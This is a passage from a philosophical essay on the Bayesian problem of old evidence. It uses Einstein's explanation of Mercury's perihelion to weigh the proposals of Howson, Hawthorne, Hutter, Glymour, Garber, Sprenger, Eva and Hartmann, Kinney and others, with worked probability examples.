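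The factor in favour of green cheese depends on what E is. If E is only the proportion of heads, the factor is between about 12 and 90, because 100 tosses of a fair coin give exactly 50 heads about 8 per cent of the time and exactly 60 about 1 per cent. Howson calls the factor astronomical, which is an exaggeration in this case. But if E is the exact order of heads and tails, its probability with a fair coin is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the factor is about 10³⁰, far more than Mercury gives general relativity on either reading of the error. Nobody would accept the cheese hypothesis, because its prior is zero or close to it.

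The prior also determines whether the choice of standard deviation matters. If the prior odds on general relativity were one to a million, the smaller Bayes factor of 10⁸ would still make the posterior odds 100 to 1 in its favour. At prior odds of one to a billion, the same factor would leave the theory with odds of 1 to 10, while the larger factor would make it practically certain. Howson mentions Paul Dirac, who thought all his life that quantum electrodynamics was fundamentally wrong, although it predicted the magnetism of the electron correctly to 11 decimal places.

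Howson needs only a prior for general relativity that is not negligible. He doesn't give a precise number, which he thinks would be misleading. He argues for a non-negligible prior from the theory's simplicity, unity, and success in predicting M without special assumptions. He also suggests that the priors might reflect the opinion of leading scientists. Physicists accepted the theory so quickly after its early tests, he says, that they must already have had some confidence in it.

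This last argument is awkward for an objective theory because it bases the prior on what people believed, and those people already knew about Mercury. Einstein's calculation may be part of why they thought well of the theory. If so, M helped raise the prior and is then counted again in the Bayes factor. Justifying a high prior by the theory's success in predicting M also counts M twice. Simplicity and unity don't have this problem, and they may be enough, since a prior of one in a thousand would do. But someone still has to judge how much simplicity should raise the prior.

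### Where objective priors come from

The traditional rule for objective priors is to treat all possibilities alike unless there is a reason to favour one, but the result depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we know nothing about a coin's chance of landing heads, θ. If all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally probable, the probability that θ is below 1/4 is 1/4. But we could instead describe the coin by the square root of θ, which also runs from 0 to 1. If all values of the square root are equally probable, the probability that θ is below 1/4 is 1/2, because θ is below 1/4 exactly when its square root is below 1/2.

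Jeffreys and later statisticians found rules that avoid this particular contradiction, but Howson admits that the search for priors that contain no information has been mired in "paradox and controversy". He doubts that the aim makes sense, because it would treat a serious scientific theory the same as one invented to explain a single experiment. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks on her blog, Error Statistics, what such priors mean if they are not degrees of belief. *Degrees of belief as basis for scientific reasoning* (2012) objects more broadly that attempts to solve a generalised version of the old-evidence problem all depend on a person's very first assignment of probabilities, and so lead back to the problem of priors.

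Climenhaga's version of the view is less vulnerable to these objections because he does not assume that degrees of support are unique or precise. There might be several acceptable support functions for people to choose from, and M would support general relativity on every function that gives the theory a prior above zero and a higher likelihood than its rivals. This fits the case of Mercury well. But the more functions we allow, the less we can use the relation to settle scientists' disagreements about a theory, and that use was one of the attractions of an objective relation.

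### Can the rival theory stand in for not-H?

The Bayes factor requires P(M|not-H). Howson replaces this with the probability of M on classical theory, on the grounds that classical theory was the only alternative anyone took seriously. This is a good approximation only if all other alternatives to H can be ignored.

Rosenkrantz quotes Glymour's observation that several rivals to Einstein's theory of gravity could accommodate Mercury's anomaly, usually with arbitrary parameters that physicists had to fit to the observations. For instance, Henri Poincaré's extension of an earlier theory by Hendrik Lorentz could match the measured advance of Mercury's perihelion by adjusting a parameter, but other settings would have matched infinitely many other advances. Arthur Eddington, who helped lead the British eclipse expeditions of 1919, thought such theories were not on the same footing as Einstein's.

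Rosenkrantz explains why they were not by averaging the likelihood of M over all the values that a theory's parameters could take. If a theory could produce any advance from −100 to 100 seconds, all equally probable beforehand, its average likelihood for an advance between 40 and 50 is 0.05. General relativity had no such freedom, and its likelihood is 20 times higher. So M favours general relativity over the adjustable theories too, and Rosenkrantz's method explains Eddington's attitude well. But a factor of 20 is far smaller than 10⁸, and physicists who took such a theory seriously would have needed other reasons to reject it.

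"Not-H" also includes theories that nobody has thought of. The catch-all hypothesis is the claim that no theory formulated so far is true, and Mayo objects that scientists can never list everything it contains. Giving it even a small probability can greatly change the Bayes factor. Suppose that, if general relativity is false, classical theory has a probability of 0.99 and some unknown theory has a probability of 0.01, and that the unknown theory might produce any advance from −100 to 100. Then P(M|not-H) is at least 0.01 × 0.05, and the Bayes factor is at most 2,000.

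So Howson's substitution does not give a good estimate of the size of the Bayes factor. This affects his main conclusion much less, because a factor of 2,000, or even 20, is still strong support. As with the counterfactual method, it is hard to see what could justify a factor close to 1.

### Hawthorne's two kinds of probability

James Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, argues that Bayesians need one probability function for the degrees of belief that guide decisions and another for how strongly evidence supports hypotheses. He thinks the problem of old evidence arises because they have used the first for both purposes, and that the problem is much more extensive than people realise.

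Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2, and any test of whether it is fair has to use that figure. But someone who already knows that it landed heads has a credence of 1 in heads, on any hypothesis about the coin. Much weaker knowledge also changes the credence. Suppose the person becomes certain only that either the coin landed heads or Jim won't like the outcome, and there is a 10 per cent chance that Jim dislikes the outcome, whichever way the coin lands. On the hypothesis that the coin is fair, this disjunction had a probability of 0.55, so learning it raises the person's credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. People learn things like this all the time, so their credence in an outcome given a hypothesis will rarely match the likelihood that the hypothesis implies.

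Hawthorne therefore doesn't let a support function give E a probability of 1 merely because everyone is certain of it. He compares doing so to leaving a premise out of a proof. We shouldn't write that "if E, then A" entails A just because we know E, since this hides that the conclusion depends on E. In the same way, a support function that gives E a probability of 1 hides how much the support for H depends on E.

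The many support functions in Hawthorne's account agree, at least roughly, about likelihoods, because scientists who disagreed widely about what a hypothesis led them to expect would not really be testing the same hypothesis. They can differ in their priors, which represent plausibility arguments separate from the evidence in question. He gives continental drift as an example. Africa and South America have coasts that match in shape and geology, and their plants and animals are closely related. Nobody can calculate exact likelihoods for these facts, but they are clearly much more probable if the continents were once joined than if they had always been where they are now. Geologists still largely dismissed this evidence until the 1960s, because they knew of no plausible way for continents to move through the ocean floor.

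Hawthorne acknowledges that the catch-all seldom has an objective likelihood. We can avoid the catch-all by comparing two named theories at a time, since the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. We then learn how strongly M favours general relativity over classical theory, but not how probable general relativity is.

Howson thinks Hawthorne's proposal largely repeats the objective theory and is mistaken where the two differ. Karl Popper's followers hold that every general scientific hypothesis has a probability of zero. One of them could adopt Hawthorne's account, choose a support function with those priors, and conclude that general relativity has a posterior of zero after M. So the account doesn't explain why scientists thought that M strongly confirmed general relativity. Howson also sees no need for a separate belief function,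 because Hawthorne requires people's beliefs to be aligned with their degrees of support.

The first criticism is fair, but it applies to Howson as well. He rules out the Popperian's priors by appealing to simplicity and expert opinion, and Hawthorne can do the same, since he says priors should rest on arguments, not whim. The second criticism seems mistaken. An astronomer predicting where Mercury will be next year should use the measured advance, and so needs a probability function on which M is certain or nearly certain. The same astronomer needs a different function to assess how strongly M supports Einstein's theory.

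### A universal prior

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter does offer a rule for the priors. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, builds on work by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s and sets the prior of a hypothesis at

P(H) = 2^(−K(H))

where K(H) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that specifies H. Each additional bit halves the prior, so hypotheses with short descriptions have an advantage, but every hypothesis that a program can specify has a prior above zero. Changing from θ to its square root makes little difference, because a short program can convert one into the other.

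The prior of H does not depend on whether anyone knows E or when anyone thought of H, so Hutter concludes that the problem of old evidence is formally solved. He adds that the prior automatically penalises theories rigged to fit known data, because such theories have to contain the data in some form, which makes their descriptions longer.

To entail the exact order of 100 tosses, the green-cheese hypothesis has to include that order, which takes about 100 bits if the tosses have no pattern. The penalty for those bits reduces its prior by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. Its likelihood is 2¹⁰⁰ times that of the fair-coin hypothesis, so the gain and the loss cancel. Its claim about the moon takes more bits, which lower the prior further, and the tosses provide no evidence to offset this.

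The penalty is small when there is little to copy. Someone could patch classical theory by adding that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 45 seconds per century. Picking one 10-second interval from a range of 200 seconds takes between 4 and 5 bits, which corresponds to the factor of 20 that Rosenkrantz's averaging gave. Stating that there is a correction and that it applies to Mercury takes a few more. Beyond this, the comparison between the patched theory and general relativity depends on which has the shorter program apart from the patch, and that difference in length could easily exceed the penalty, whichever theory it favors.

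We can't find out by calculation, because no program can compute K(H) for every H. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language can add or remove a fixed number of bits, which matters little for a very long series of observations but could reverse a verdict that rests on a single number like Mercury's advance. Hutter lists both as problems and says predictions from short sequences of data can be arbitrary.

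One of his remedies measures a theory's length relative to everything scientists already know, so a theory counts as simple if they can state it briefly in terms of that knowledge. But if that knowledge includes E, a rigged theory can refer to E instead of copying it, and the penalty disappears. His other remedy avoids this by treating all existing knowledge as part of the data that a theory has to predict. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, from 2009, still lists old evidence as a problem and concedes that the arguments for Solomonoff's approach are probably not yet enough to convince scientists.

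### Glymour's bootstraps

Glymour's own alternative does not use probabilities. He proposed using some of a theory's hypotheses to deduce instances of its other hypotheses from the evidence. He called this "bootstrapping", because the theory helps to test its own parts. The evidence supports a hypothesis if, together with the theory, it determines the quantities in the hypothesis and they are related as the hypothesis requires. It must also have been possible for different evidence to produce a counterexample.

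Rosenkrantz explains this with an example from Glymour's book, the hypothesis that planets further from the centre of motion take longer to go round. In Copernicus's theory, observations determine both the relative sizes of the orbits and the planets' periods. Venus gets further from the sun in the sky than Mercury ever does, so its orbit must be larger. Mercury overtakes the Earth every 116 days and Venus every 584 days, and since the Earth takes 365 days to go round the sun, their periods must be 88 and 225 days. Venus therefore has the larger orbit and the longer period, as the hypothesis requires, but different observations could have given the opposite result.

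In Ptolemy's theory, where everything goes round the Earth, the same observations do not fix the relative sizes of the orbits. Ptolemaic astronomers assumed the hypothesis to decide which planets were further away, so they could not also test it. The observations therefore support the hypothesis relative to Copernicus's theory but not relative to Ptolemy's. The account doesn't involve anyone's credences, so it doesn't matter that astronomers had known the relevant facts for centuries.

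Rosenkrantz objects that it is too strict to require the evidence to fix every quantity separately. Newton tested his law of gravitation by comparing the moon's motion with the fall of objects on Earth. The law involves both the gravitational constant and the mass of the Earth. Newton could not determine either one, but he could determine their product, which equals the acceleration of falling objects multiplied by the square of the Earth's radius. Using this product and a distance to the moon of 60 Earth radii, the law gives the moon a period of about 27.2 days. The observed period is 27.3 days, and it would be strange to deny that such close agreement supported Newton's law.

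Glymour replied that his requirement was only "prima facie" and allowed exceptions. But he needs some way to tell when evidence that fixes only a combination of quantities is good enough. Rosenkrantz thinks Bayesians already have one, because the moon's period was much more probable if Newton's law was true than if it was false. He argues that bootstrapping in general amounts to finding evidence that the hypothesis and the rest of the theory together entail, but that the rest of the theory alone does not make certain. If these probabilities were credences, no old evidence could meet the second condition, since its probability would be 1 with or without the hypothesis. Rosenkrantz can therefore translate Glymour's account into Bayesian terms only if the probabilities measure support rather than belief.

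## Learning that the theory explains the evidence

If support is a timeless relation, Mercury's anomaly supported general relativity just as strongly before Einstein's calculation as after it. This leaves the dynamic problem of explaining why the calculation made him more confident. Some philosophers have developed an idea Glymour considered, that Einstein became more confident because he discovered how the theory bears on the old fact. This discovery was new, so Bayesians could keep their definition of confirmation.

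Let R be the claim that H entails E or, in some versions, that H explains E. Van Fraassen describes the proposal as a correction to ordinary speech, in which people say that E confirms H although the confirmation comes from something they have just learned about E. He reports that Richard Jeffrey wanted to rename the difficulty "the problem of new explanation".

### Making entailment something a person can learn

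Standard Bayesian theory rules out this answer. Bayesians call credences coherent if they never lead a person to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If H entails E, it does so however the world turns out, so a bet against R is certain to lose. A coherent person must therefore be certain of R, and of every other logical truth, from the start. This idealisation is called logical omniscience.

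In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber blamed the whole dynamic problem on the assumption of logical omniscience. A logically omniscient scientist sees at once which known facts a new hypothesis entails. The first probability she gives the hypothesis already takes those facts into account, so they can't raise it further. Real scientists have to work out the consequences, which can take a long time. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred system about eighteen centuries before Copernicus showed that such a system explains why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

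Garber also found the idealisation absurd in itself. Under it, people are irrational if they don't know the smallest prime number above a million (1,000,003), but not if they don't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

He considered two ways to represent learning a logical truth. In the first, a person who learns R sets P(E|H) to 1 and adjusts other credences until they are coherent again. This doesn't help with old evidence, because P(E|H) is already 1 when E is certain. In the second, the person conditionalizes on R like any other fact, which requires P(R) to be below 1.

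To allow this, Garber stopped treating Bayesian theory as a "scientific robot" that reasons in a complete language of science. He compared the theory instead to a hand-held calculator, into which scientists enter only the sentences that matter to their problem. They enter H, E and R as units with no internal structure. They know that R means "H entails E", but the calculation doesn't use this meaning, so coherence no longer requires R to have a probability of 0 or 1.

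Garber adds one constraint to give R a little of its meaning. Anyone who is certain of both H and R must also be certain of E:

P(H & R & E) = P(H & R)

He proves that coherent credences can satisfy this constraint and still leave a person uncertain about almost every claim of entailment. A further theorem deals with old evidence. With a few exceptions, for any H and E and any intermediate credences in H and R, there are infinitely many probability functions that make E certain and P(H|R) greater than P(H). In his example, H and R each have a probability of 0.4:

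| | R is true | R is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On learning R, the person's credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although E was certain all along.

This proves that such a rise is possible, but not that anyone ought to have credences like these. If we change the top row to 0.08 and 0.32 and the bottom row to 0.32 and 0.28, H and R still have a probability of 0.4 each, but learning R now lowers the credence in H to 0.2. Garber's constraint can't rule out these credences, because it holds automatically whenever E is certain. Ilkka Niiniluoto published a similar proposal the same year, and according to Sprenger it has the same gap.

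Garber knew that someone still had to show that scientists such as Einstein were at first uncertain of R, that their credences were of the kind that learning R would raise, and that discovering R did raise them. His intuition was that the historical cases would meet these conditions.

Ellery Eells raised a more basic objection, which Howson repeats. Garber's reasoner may be certain of "if H, then E", because it is a tautology, and still be unsure whether H entails E. Howson calls this "selective blindness", since the bets are coherent only as long as nobody considers what R means. Garber replies that a person can know that a sentence is true without knowing that it is logically valid. He adds that we could require certainty about the simplest entailments without losing much, since the entailments that matter in science are more complicated.

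The blindness is real, but anyone who has not finished a calculation seems to be blind to its result in this way. In October 1915, a bookmaker who had already solved Einstein's equations could have won money from him, just as a bookmaker who hears racing results early can win money from bettors. Nobody calls those bettors irrational for losing.

Garber's formalism can accommodate any connection between theory and evidence, including Glymour's bootstrapping, because R is only a label in the calculation. Garber also argues that Glymour needs something like this formalism. For almost any hypothesis and any data, some auxiliary theory will let the data bootstrap the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is about physics and the data come from a sociological survey. Glymour says little about how to tell which of these bootstrapping connections support a hypothesis well.

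### When the discovery should raise credence

Jeffrey tried to say when learning R raises the probability of H. Let N be the claim that H entails not-E. As Sprenger presents the argument, the person is certain of E and uncertain about H, R and N. R and N can't both be true, and anyone who accepts H and N must accept not-E. Jeffrey's last assumption is that the person's credence in H would not fall on learning that H settles whether E is true, without learning which way:

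P(H|R or N) ≥ P(H)

Since E is certain, H and N can't both be true, so P(H & N) = 0. The probability of "H and either R or N" is therefore just P(H & R), and the assumption gives

P(H & R) ≥ P(H) × [P(R) + P(N)]

Dividing both sides by P(R),

P(H|R) ≥ P(H) × [1 + P(N)/P(R)]

which is greater than P(H). The theory could have contradicted a known fact, and it gains because it turned out to entail that fact.

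Jeffrey defended his last assumption with the example of Newton. Newton was convinced that his theory of gravitation would have implications for the tides before he knew whether they would be correct, and he counted having such implications in the theory's favour. Sprenger thinks this argument confuses a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. Popper recommended theories that make many precise predictions, but he considered them less probable because they can be wrong in more ways.

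John Earman noticed that if a person thinks R and N equally probable, Jeffrey's formula makes P(H|R) at least twice P(H), so P(H) can't be above 0.5. Sprenger asks why old evidence should not also confirm theories that are already probable.

Earman considered two replacements for the assumption. One is that H is more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor not-E. Sprenger objects that this is very close to what we wanted to prove. The other, which also comes from Jeffrey, is that the person is certain from the start that H entails either E or not-E. Earman thought this too strong, since scientists often find out only gradually whether a theory bears on a fact. Even Einstein's paper on Mercury was incomplete, because he had not proved that his solution to the field equations was the only one that fitted the conditions.

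None of these assumptions holds for every theory and every fact, but the Mercury example requires only that one hold in that case. Suppose a physicist is certain of the anomaly, has a credence of 0.2 in general relativity, and thinks there is an even chance that the theory gives a definite figure for Mercury, whether or not it is true. If the theory is true, any definite figure must lie in the measured range of 40 to 50. If it is false, the figure is equally likely to lie anywhere from −100 to 100, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of falling in that range. The probability of R is then 0.5 if the theory is true and 0.025 if it is false. On learning R, the physicist multiplies the odds by 20, and the credence in general relativity rises from 0.2 to 0.83.

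The figures are invented, but the physicist's credence in the anomaly is 1 throughout, so this is a case of old evidence. It satisfies Jeffrey's assumption in the weakest form, in which learning that the theory gives a definite figure doesn't change the theory's probability. Earman's limit of 0.5 is also less worrying than it seems, because someone who is certain of E and 80 per cent confident in H should expect H to agree with E if it bears on E at all, and so has little reason to think R and N equally probable.

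### Sprenger's theorem

Sprenger avoids assumptions about whether bold theories are more or less probable. His probabilities are counterfactual credences, in this case those of a scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know the whole record of observations or everything that the theories entail. There are three conditions:

1. P(E|H & R) = 1
2. P(E|not-H & R) = P(E|not-H & not-R) > 0
3. P(E|H & not-R) < [P(not-R|not-H) / P(R|not-H)] × [P(R|H) / P(not-R|H)]

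From these he proves that P(H|E & R) > P(H|E), which means that once the scientist has taken E into account, learning that H entails E further raises their credence in H.

The first condition holds because H and R together entail E. A second version of the theorem allows this probability to be slightly below 1, for cases where the proof of R is so complicated that scientists don't fully trust it, or where H explains E without entailing it.

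Sprenger illustrates the second condition with a man called Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. Steven says he would have bought a new winter jacket if he had gone. His remark shouldn't change our estimate of whether he will buy one. Similarly, if we know a theory is false, we learn nothing about E from hearing that the theory predicts it.

That is right for Nostradamus, whom Sprenger also mentions, but less so for a false theory that is nearly true. Newton's theory is false, yet we would be foolish to ignore its prediction of an eclipse. In such cases, even if H is false, E is more probable if H entails it, so R confirms H less than the theorem suggests.

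The third condition is easy to interpret when R is equally probable whether or not H is true. The right-hand side is then 1, so the condition requires only that E would not be certain if H were true but did not entail E.

Suppose H has a probability of 0.2, and R has a probability of 0.3 whether or not H is true. E has a probability of 0.1 if H is false and 0.2 if H is true but does not entail it. The likelihood of E on H is an average over the two possibilities for R:

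P(E|H) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

Taking E into account raises the credence in H to

P(H|E) = 0.2 × 0.44 / (0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.52

When the scientist also learns R, the likelihood of E on H rises from 0.44 to 1, and

P(H|E & R) = 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

To model a nearly true theory, we can raise the probability of E to 0.3 when H is false but entails E. Learning R then raises the credence only from 0.41 to 0.45.

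Eva and Hartmann object that nothing justifies the third condition in general. Someone sitting at a desk may be very confident that it is sunny outside, although their sitting there neither entails nor explains the sunshine. P(E|H & not-R) can therefore be as close to 1 as we like. The algebra supports their objection, because given the first two conditions, the third is equivalent to the conclusion that R raises the probability of H.

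This makes the theorem less of a discovery than it seems, but the new form is useful because it breaks the conclusion into probabilities that people can judge separately. The sunshine example also isn't much of a counterexample. When R is equally probable either way, the third condition still holds if that probability is 0.99 and fails only if it is 1. At 0.99 the rise is tiny, as it should be, because a theory deserves little credit for entailing something we expected anyway.

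Eva and Hartmann also doubt that Sprenger's description picks out one set of credences. Competent scientists who know the same data often disagree about likelihoods, and Eva and Hartmann cite cosmologists' disputes about dark matter as an example. However, the argument needs only that all the reasonable figures satisfy the conditions, not that scientists agree on one.

### Real scientists already knew E

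Fabian Pregel, in his 2023 discussion, accepts Sprenger's theorem but denies that it solves the dynamic problem. A solution must show that P(H|R) > P(H) for someone whose credence in E is 1, whereas Sprenger's result concerns someone who does not know E. Garber had made the same point about counterfactual answers, which he thought suited only the static problem.

Pregel shows that the effect almost vanishes when E is nearly certain. This weakens the reply that Sprenger's credences could be close to Einstein's real ones because nobody is completely certain of E. If we change the example so that E has a probability of 0.999 both when H is false and when H is true but does not entail E, learning R raises the credence in H by only about 0.0001. He adds that as P(E) approaches 1, the third condition becomes the requirement that R is more probable if H is true than if H is false. He finds this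 requirement odd and thinks it may hold in some cases but not others.

Pregel considers but rejects a better reply. We can treat Sprenger's probabilities as the starting point and let the scientist conditionalize on E. In the original example, this gives the scientist actual credences of 1 in E, 0.52 in H and 0.5 in R. Learning R then raises the credence in H to 0.71, and nothing in this last step is counterfactual. This reply also gives a reason for the requirement that Pregel finds odd. Before the scientist took E into account, R had a probability of 0.3 whether or not H was true, but afterwards it has a probability of 0.68 if H is true and still 0.3 if H is false, because a true theory of the matter is likely to explain a fact that we know to be true.

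Pregel argues that if the actual credences come from conditionalizing on E, the old-evidence problem returns for them. It does return for E, which can't raise the credence in H a second time. But his objection seems mistaken about R, because the problem would return for R only if the scientist were already certain of R, and the approach starts from the assumption that the scientist isn't.

He is right that the starting credences need a defence, since choosing them raises the same difficulties as judging E as if it were unknown. But Einstein need not have gone through these steps. It is enough that in early November 1915 he thought his equations were more likely to give the right figure for Mercury if they were true than if they were false, and it would be surprising if he hadn't.

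In their 2019 book, Sprenger and Hartmann say the theorem answers a "hybrid" problem. They ask whether R should confirm H for scientists in general, and leave aside why it did so for the person who discovered it. Pregel agrees that this is worth explaining, because even a counterfactual account has to allow for people who work out a theory's consequences over time, but he considers it a different problem from the dynamic one.

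### Being the only theory that accounts for the evidence

Hartmann had already tried another route with Branden Fitelson in 2015. They let R mean that H adequately explains E, whether or not H entails it, and they also considered whether H's best competitor adequately explains E. In the version that Eva and Hartmann report, E is certain and there are four assumptions. H is more probable if it alone explains E than if neither theory does or if only the competitor does. If both explain E, H is more probable than if only the competitor does, and at least as probable as if neither does. These assumptions imply that P(H|R) > P(H).

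Eva and Hartmann found that these assumptions, though they seem reasonable, don't guarantee that a person's credence in H will rise, or even stay the same, when the person learns that H explains E and its competitor does not. Suppose H has a probability of 0.6 if both theories explain E, 0.3 if H alone does, 0.2 if neither does and 0.1 if only the competitor does. These values satisfy all four assumptions. If the person is 70 per cent confident that both theories explain E, and divides the rest equally among the other cases, their credence in H is 0.48. Learning that H alone explains E would absurdly lower it to 0.3.

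Eva and Hartmann close the gap by strengthening the fourth assumption. They now assume that H is equally probable whether both theories explain E or neither does, because in both cases E doesn't favor either theory. H then becomes more probable when the person learns that H explains E, that its competitor doesn't, or both.

They go on to propose a simpler model. What matters in real cases, they argue, is whether H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. If A is the claim that it is, they need only one assumption, that P(H|A) > P(H|not-A). People seldom become certain of A, so the model uses Jeffrey's rule for learning that changes a credence without making it 1. The new credence in H is an average of P(H|A) and P(H|not-A), weighted by the new credences in A and not-A, and it follows that

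rise in H = [P(H|A) − P(H|not-A)] × rise in A

For example, if P(H|A) is 0.8, P(H|not-A) is 0.1, and the credence in A rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the credence in H rises from 0.17 to 0.59, an increase of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

This fits the case of Mercury well. Besides Vulcan, astronomers had considered Hugo von Seeliger's suggestion that a ring of small particles around the sun was disturbing the planet. Eva and Hartmann say that neither was a serious competitor by 1915, and that the anomaly impressed people because it had remained a mystery. If another respectable theory had also explained it, Einstein's calculation would have supported his theory less. In the model, H can also gain support when a rival explanation fails, even if nobody has learned anything new about H.

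The objection that Eva and Hartmann, following Sprenger, raise against Earman can also be made to the model's one assumption. P(H|A) > P(H|not-A) is equivalent to P(H|A) > P(H), so the assumption is that A confirms H, and the conclusion is that H becomes more probable when A does. They would answer that their assumption is obviously true, whereas Earman's was not. They also connect it with work on the "no alternatives argument", in which scientists' failure to find another theory that does the same job supports the one they have. The strength of that support must depend on how hard they have looked.

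A more serious difficulty is that a theory can become much more probable without being the only one that accounts for E. Suppose exactly one of ten equally probable theories is true, and calculations show that two of them entail E and the other eight contradict it. Each of the two rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Yet A is now certainly false for both, so someone who updated only on A's falsity would lower the probability of each theory. Eva and Hartmann offer their model for cases in which all that matters is whether H is the only explanation, so it isn't meant for this example. But science has many cases like this example, and Jeffrey's approach, which is based on whether H survived the risk of contradicting E, handles them better.

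Cristina Sagrafena (2022), in *The Old Evidence Problem and the Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that both of Eva and Hartmann's models are versions of inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals. She thinks the models rely on a particular formulation of this practice, and that it is still unclear whether people reason that way. The single assumption of the second model expresses this formulation, but one assumption of the first does not.

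Sagrafena then restates the static problem in the same terms. Her answer combines counterfactual credences with the idea that explanatory considerations help people estimate the terms in Bayes's theorem. She concludes that this answer again faces the usual problems with counterfactual credences. So her reading clarifies what kind of reasoning the models describe, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities.

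### Explanations that fall short of entailment

Many explanations only make the evidence probable. In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, David Kinney (2017) accepts Garber's answer for the sake of argument, but argues that neither Hartmann and Fitelson nor Sprenger has successfully extended it to such explanations.

In one of Kinney's examples, doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and then learn that smoking explains lung cancer. It isn't obvious that this should make them more confident that the patient smokes. Suppose they already knew that 20 per cent of people smoke, and that 15 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers get the disease. Their credence that the patient smokes is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.008), or 0.79, and learning that smoking explains the disease doesn't change it. If they have only just learned the frequencies,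 those are new evidence and there is no old-evidence problem. Kinney takes this argument from William Roche and Elliott Sober, who hold that explanatory power adds no support once we know the relevant frequencies or entailments. If they are right, it is misleading to say that the explanation confirms the hypothesis.

Kinney then considers a case without frequencies. Two materials are stored together in a warehouse for the first and only time, and the warehouse catches fire. Later, scientists develop a theory that fire is likely, but not certain, when the two are close together. The fire seems to confirm the theory. Kinney argues that Hartmann and Fitelson can't explain why, because their assumptions require the theory to be more likely to explain the fire if it is true than if it is false, and without similar events we have no reason to think so.

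But there does seem to be a reason. Suppose a chemist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory but has not yet worked out whether it gives the fire a probability of 0.9 or 0.01, and thinks the two figures equally likely. If the theory is true, the fire is evidence for the higher figure and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.45/0.455, or about 0.99. If the theory is false, the fire is not evidence about the figure, and the probability that the figure is 0.9 stays at 0.5. Working out that the figure is 0.9 therefore has a Bayes factor of about 2 and raises the credence in the theory from 0.2 to 0.33.

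The chemist still learns something the theory entails, which is that the fire had a probability of 0.9. Kinney makes a similar observation about a theory that entails which line will best fit a set of data. So he may be right that learning an entailment is what confirms the theory, but theories entail probabilities as well as facts, and Garber's approach can cover more cases than Kinney allows.

Kinney argues against Sprenger that false theories often explain things well. Hotelling's model assumes that people move along a single line, yet economists use it to explain why electronics shops cluster around Tottenham Court Road in London and why political parties converge on the centre. If truth and explanatory power are unrelated, Sprenger's third condition requires E to be more probable when H is true and explains it than when H is true and doesn't. Kinney thinks known frequencies will usually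 remove this difference. They would in the smoking case, but there are no known frequencies in the warehouse case. His objection doesn't arise for general relativity, because the theory entails the anomaly.

### The cause of confidence and the evidence

Howson rejects the whole approach. He agrees that Einstein's discovery of R was almost certainly the immediate cause of the rise in confidence, but argues that this doesn't make R the evidence. A drug might also make someone more confident in general relativity, but nobody would say the drug confirmed the theory.

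On Garber's account, the physicists who said that Mercury confirmed the theory, including Einstein, were wrong about their own reason. Howson calls this a "massive explanatory failure". He also finds it bizarre that R could confirm a theory of gravity, because R is really a piece of arithmetic. R is a statement about what follows from what, and Kurt Gödel showed that such statements can be translated into statements about whole numbers.

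The comparison with the drug is unfair in one respect, because a drug would raise confidence without giving a reason, whereas Einstein could defend his new confidence by pointing to the calculation. He was more like a detective who has long known that the burglar left a size 12 footprint and learns today that a suspect wears size 12 shoes. The shoe size is the new information, but it incriminates the suspect only because of the footprint, and we would naturally call the footprint evidence against the suspect.

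The numbers in Sprenger's example still support Howson's main point. R by itself leaves the credence in H at 0.2, and it would have refuted H if E had turned out false. E raises the credence to 0.33 even if H does not entail it. R matters because it shows the scientist that E was better evidence than it had seemed. The Bayes factor of E is 4.4 for a scientist who doesn't know whether H entails E, and 10 for one who knows that it does. On this interpretation, physicists were right to say that Mercury confirmed the theory, and Garber was right that they could not have known how strongly until someone did the calculation.

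This makes the role of arithmetic less bizarre, because a theorem about numbers only has to support general relativity in combination with astronomical observations. People rely on arithmetic in this way whenever they check a theory against data. An engineer who finds a mistake in an old calculation may lose confidence in a bridge's design, even though the bridge and its measurements have not changed.

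Howson thinks his objective theory can do without any of this. He says logical omniscience is no more of a problem for probability than for deductive logic, and nobody weakens deductive logic just because people can't recognise every valid argument. In his view, rationality requires only that we can learn to accept a proof when someone shows it to us. This is a good defence of the likelihood he assigns to Mercury's anomaly, which was 1 whether or not anyone had worked it out.

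A theory that gives every true entailment a probability of 1 can't describe someone who hasn't yet seen the proof. In 1913, Einstein and Besso had to decide whether a long calculation about Mercury was worth doing. They could hardly have decided sensibly without some idea of how likely it was to succeed, and such a theory can't represent that judgment.

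## How a newly invented theory gets its first probability

Most of the answers so far assume that the scientist already has a credence in H, which the evidence can then change. Sprenger's theorem, for example, starts from probabilities for H, E and R. But people have no credence in a theory that nobody has thought of. Conditionalization only redistributes credence among hypotheses a person is already considering, so it can't assign a first credence to one they have just thought of. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

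Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, think that assigning a first probability to a new theory is a bigger problem than people usually recognise. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five strips turn positive. This has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, if the kitchen is safe and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is unsafe. If she thought the two equally probable beforehand, the odds are now 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is unsafe.

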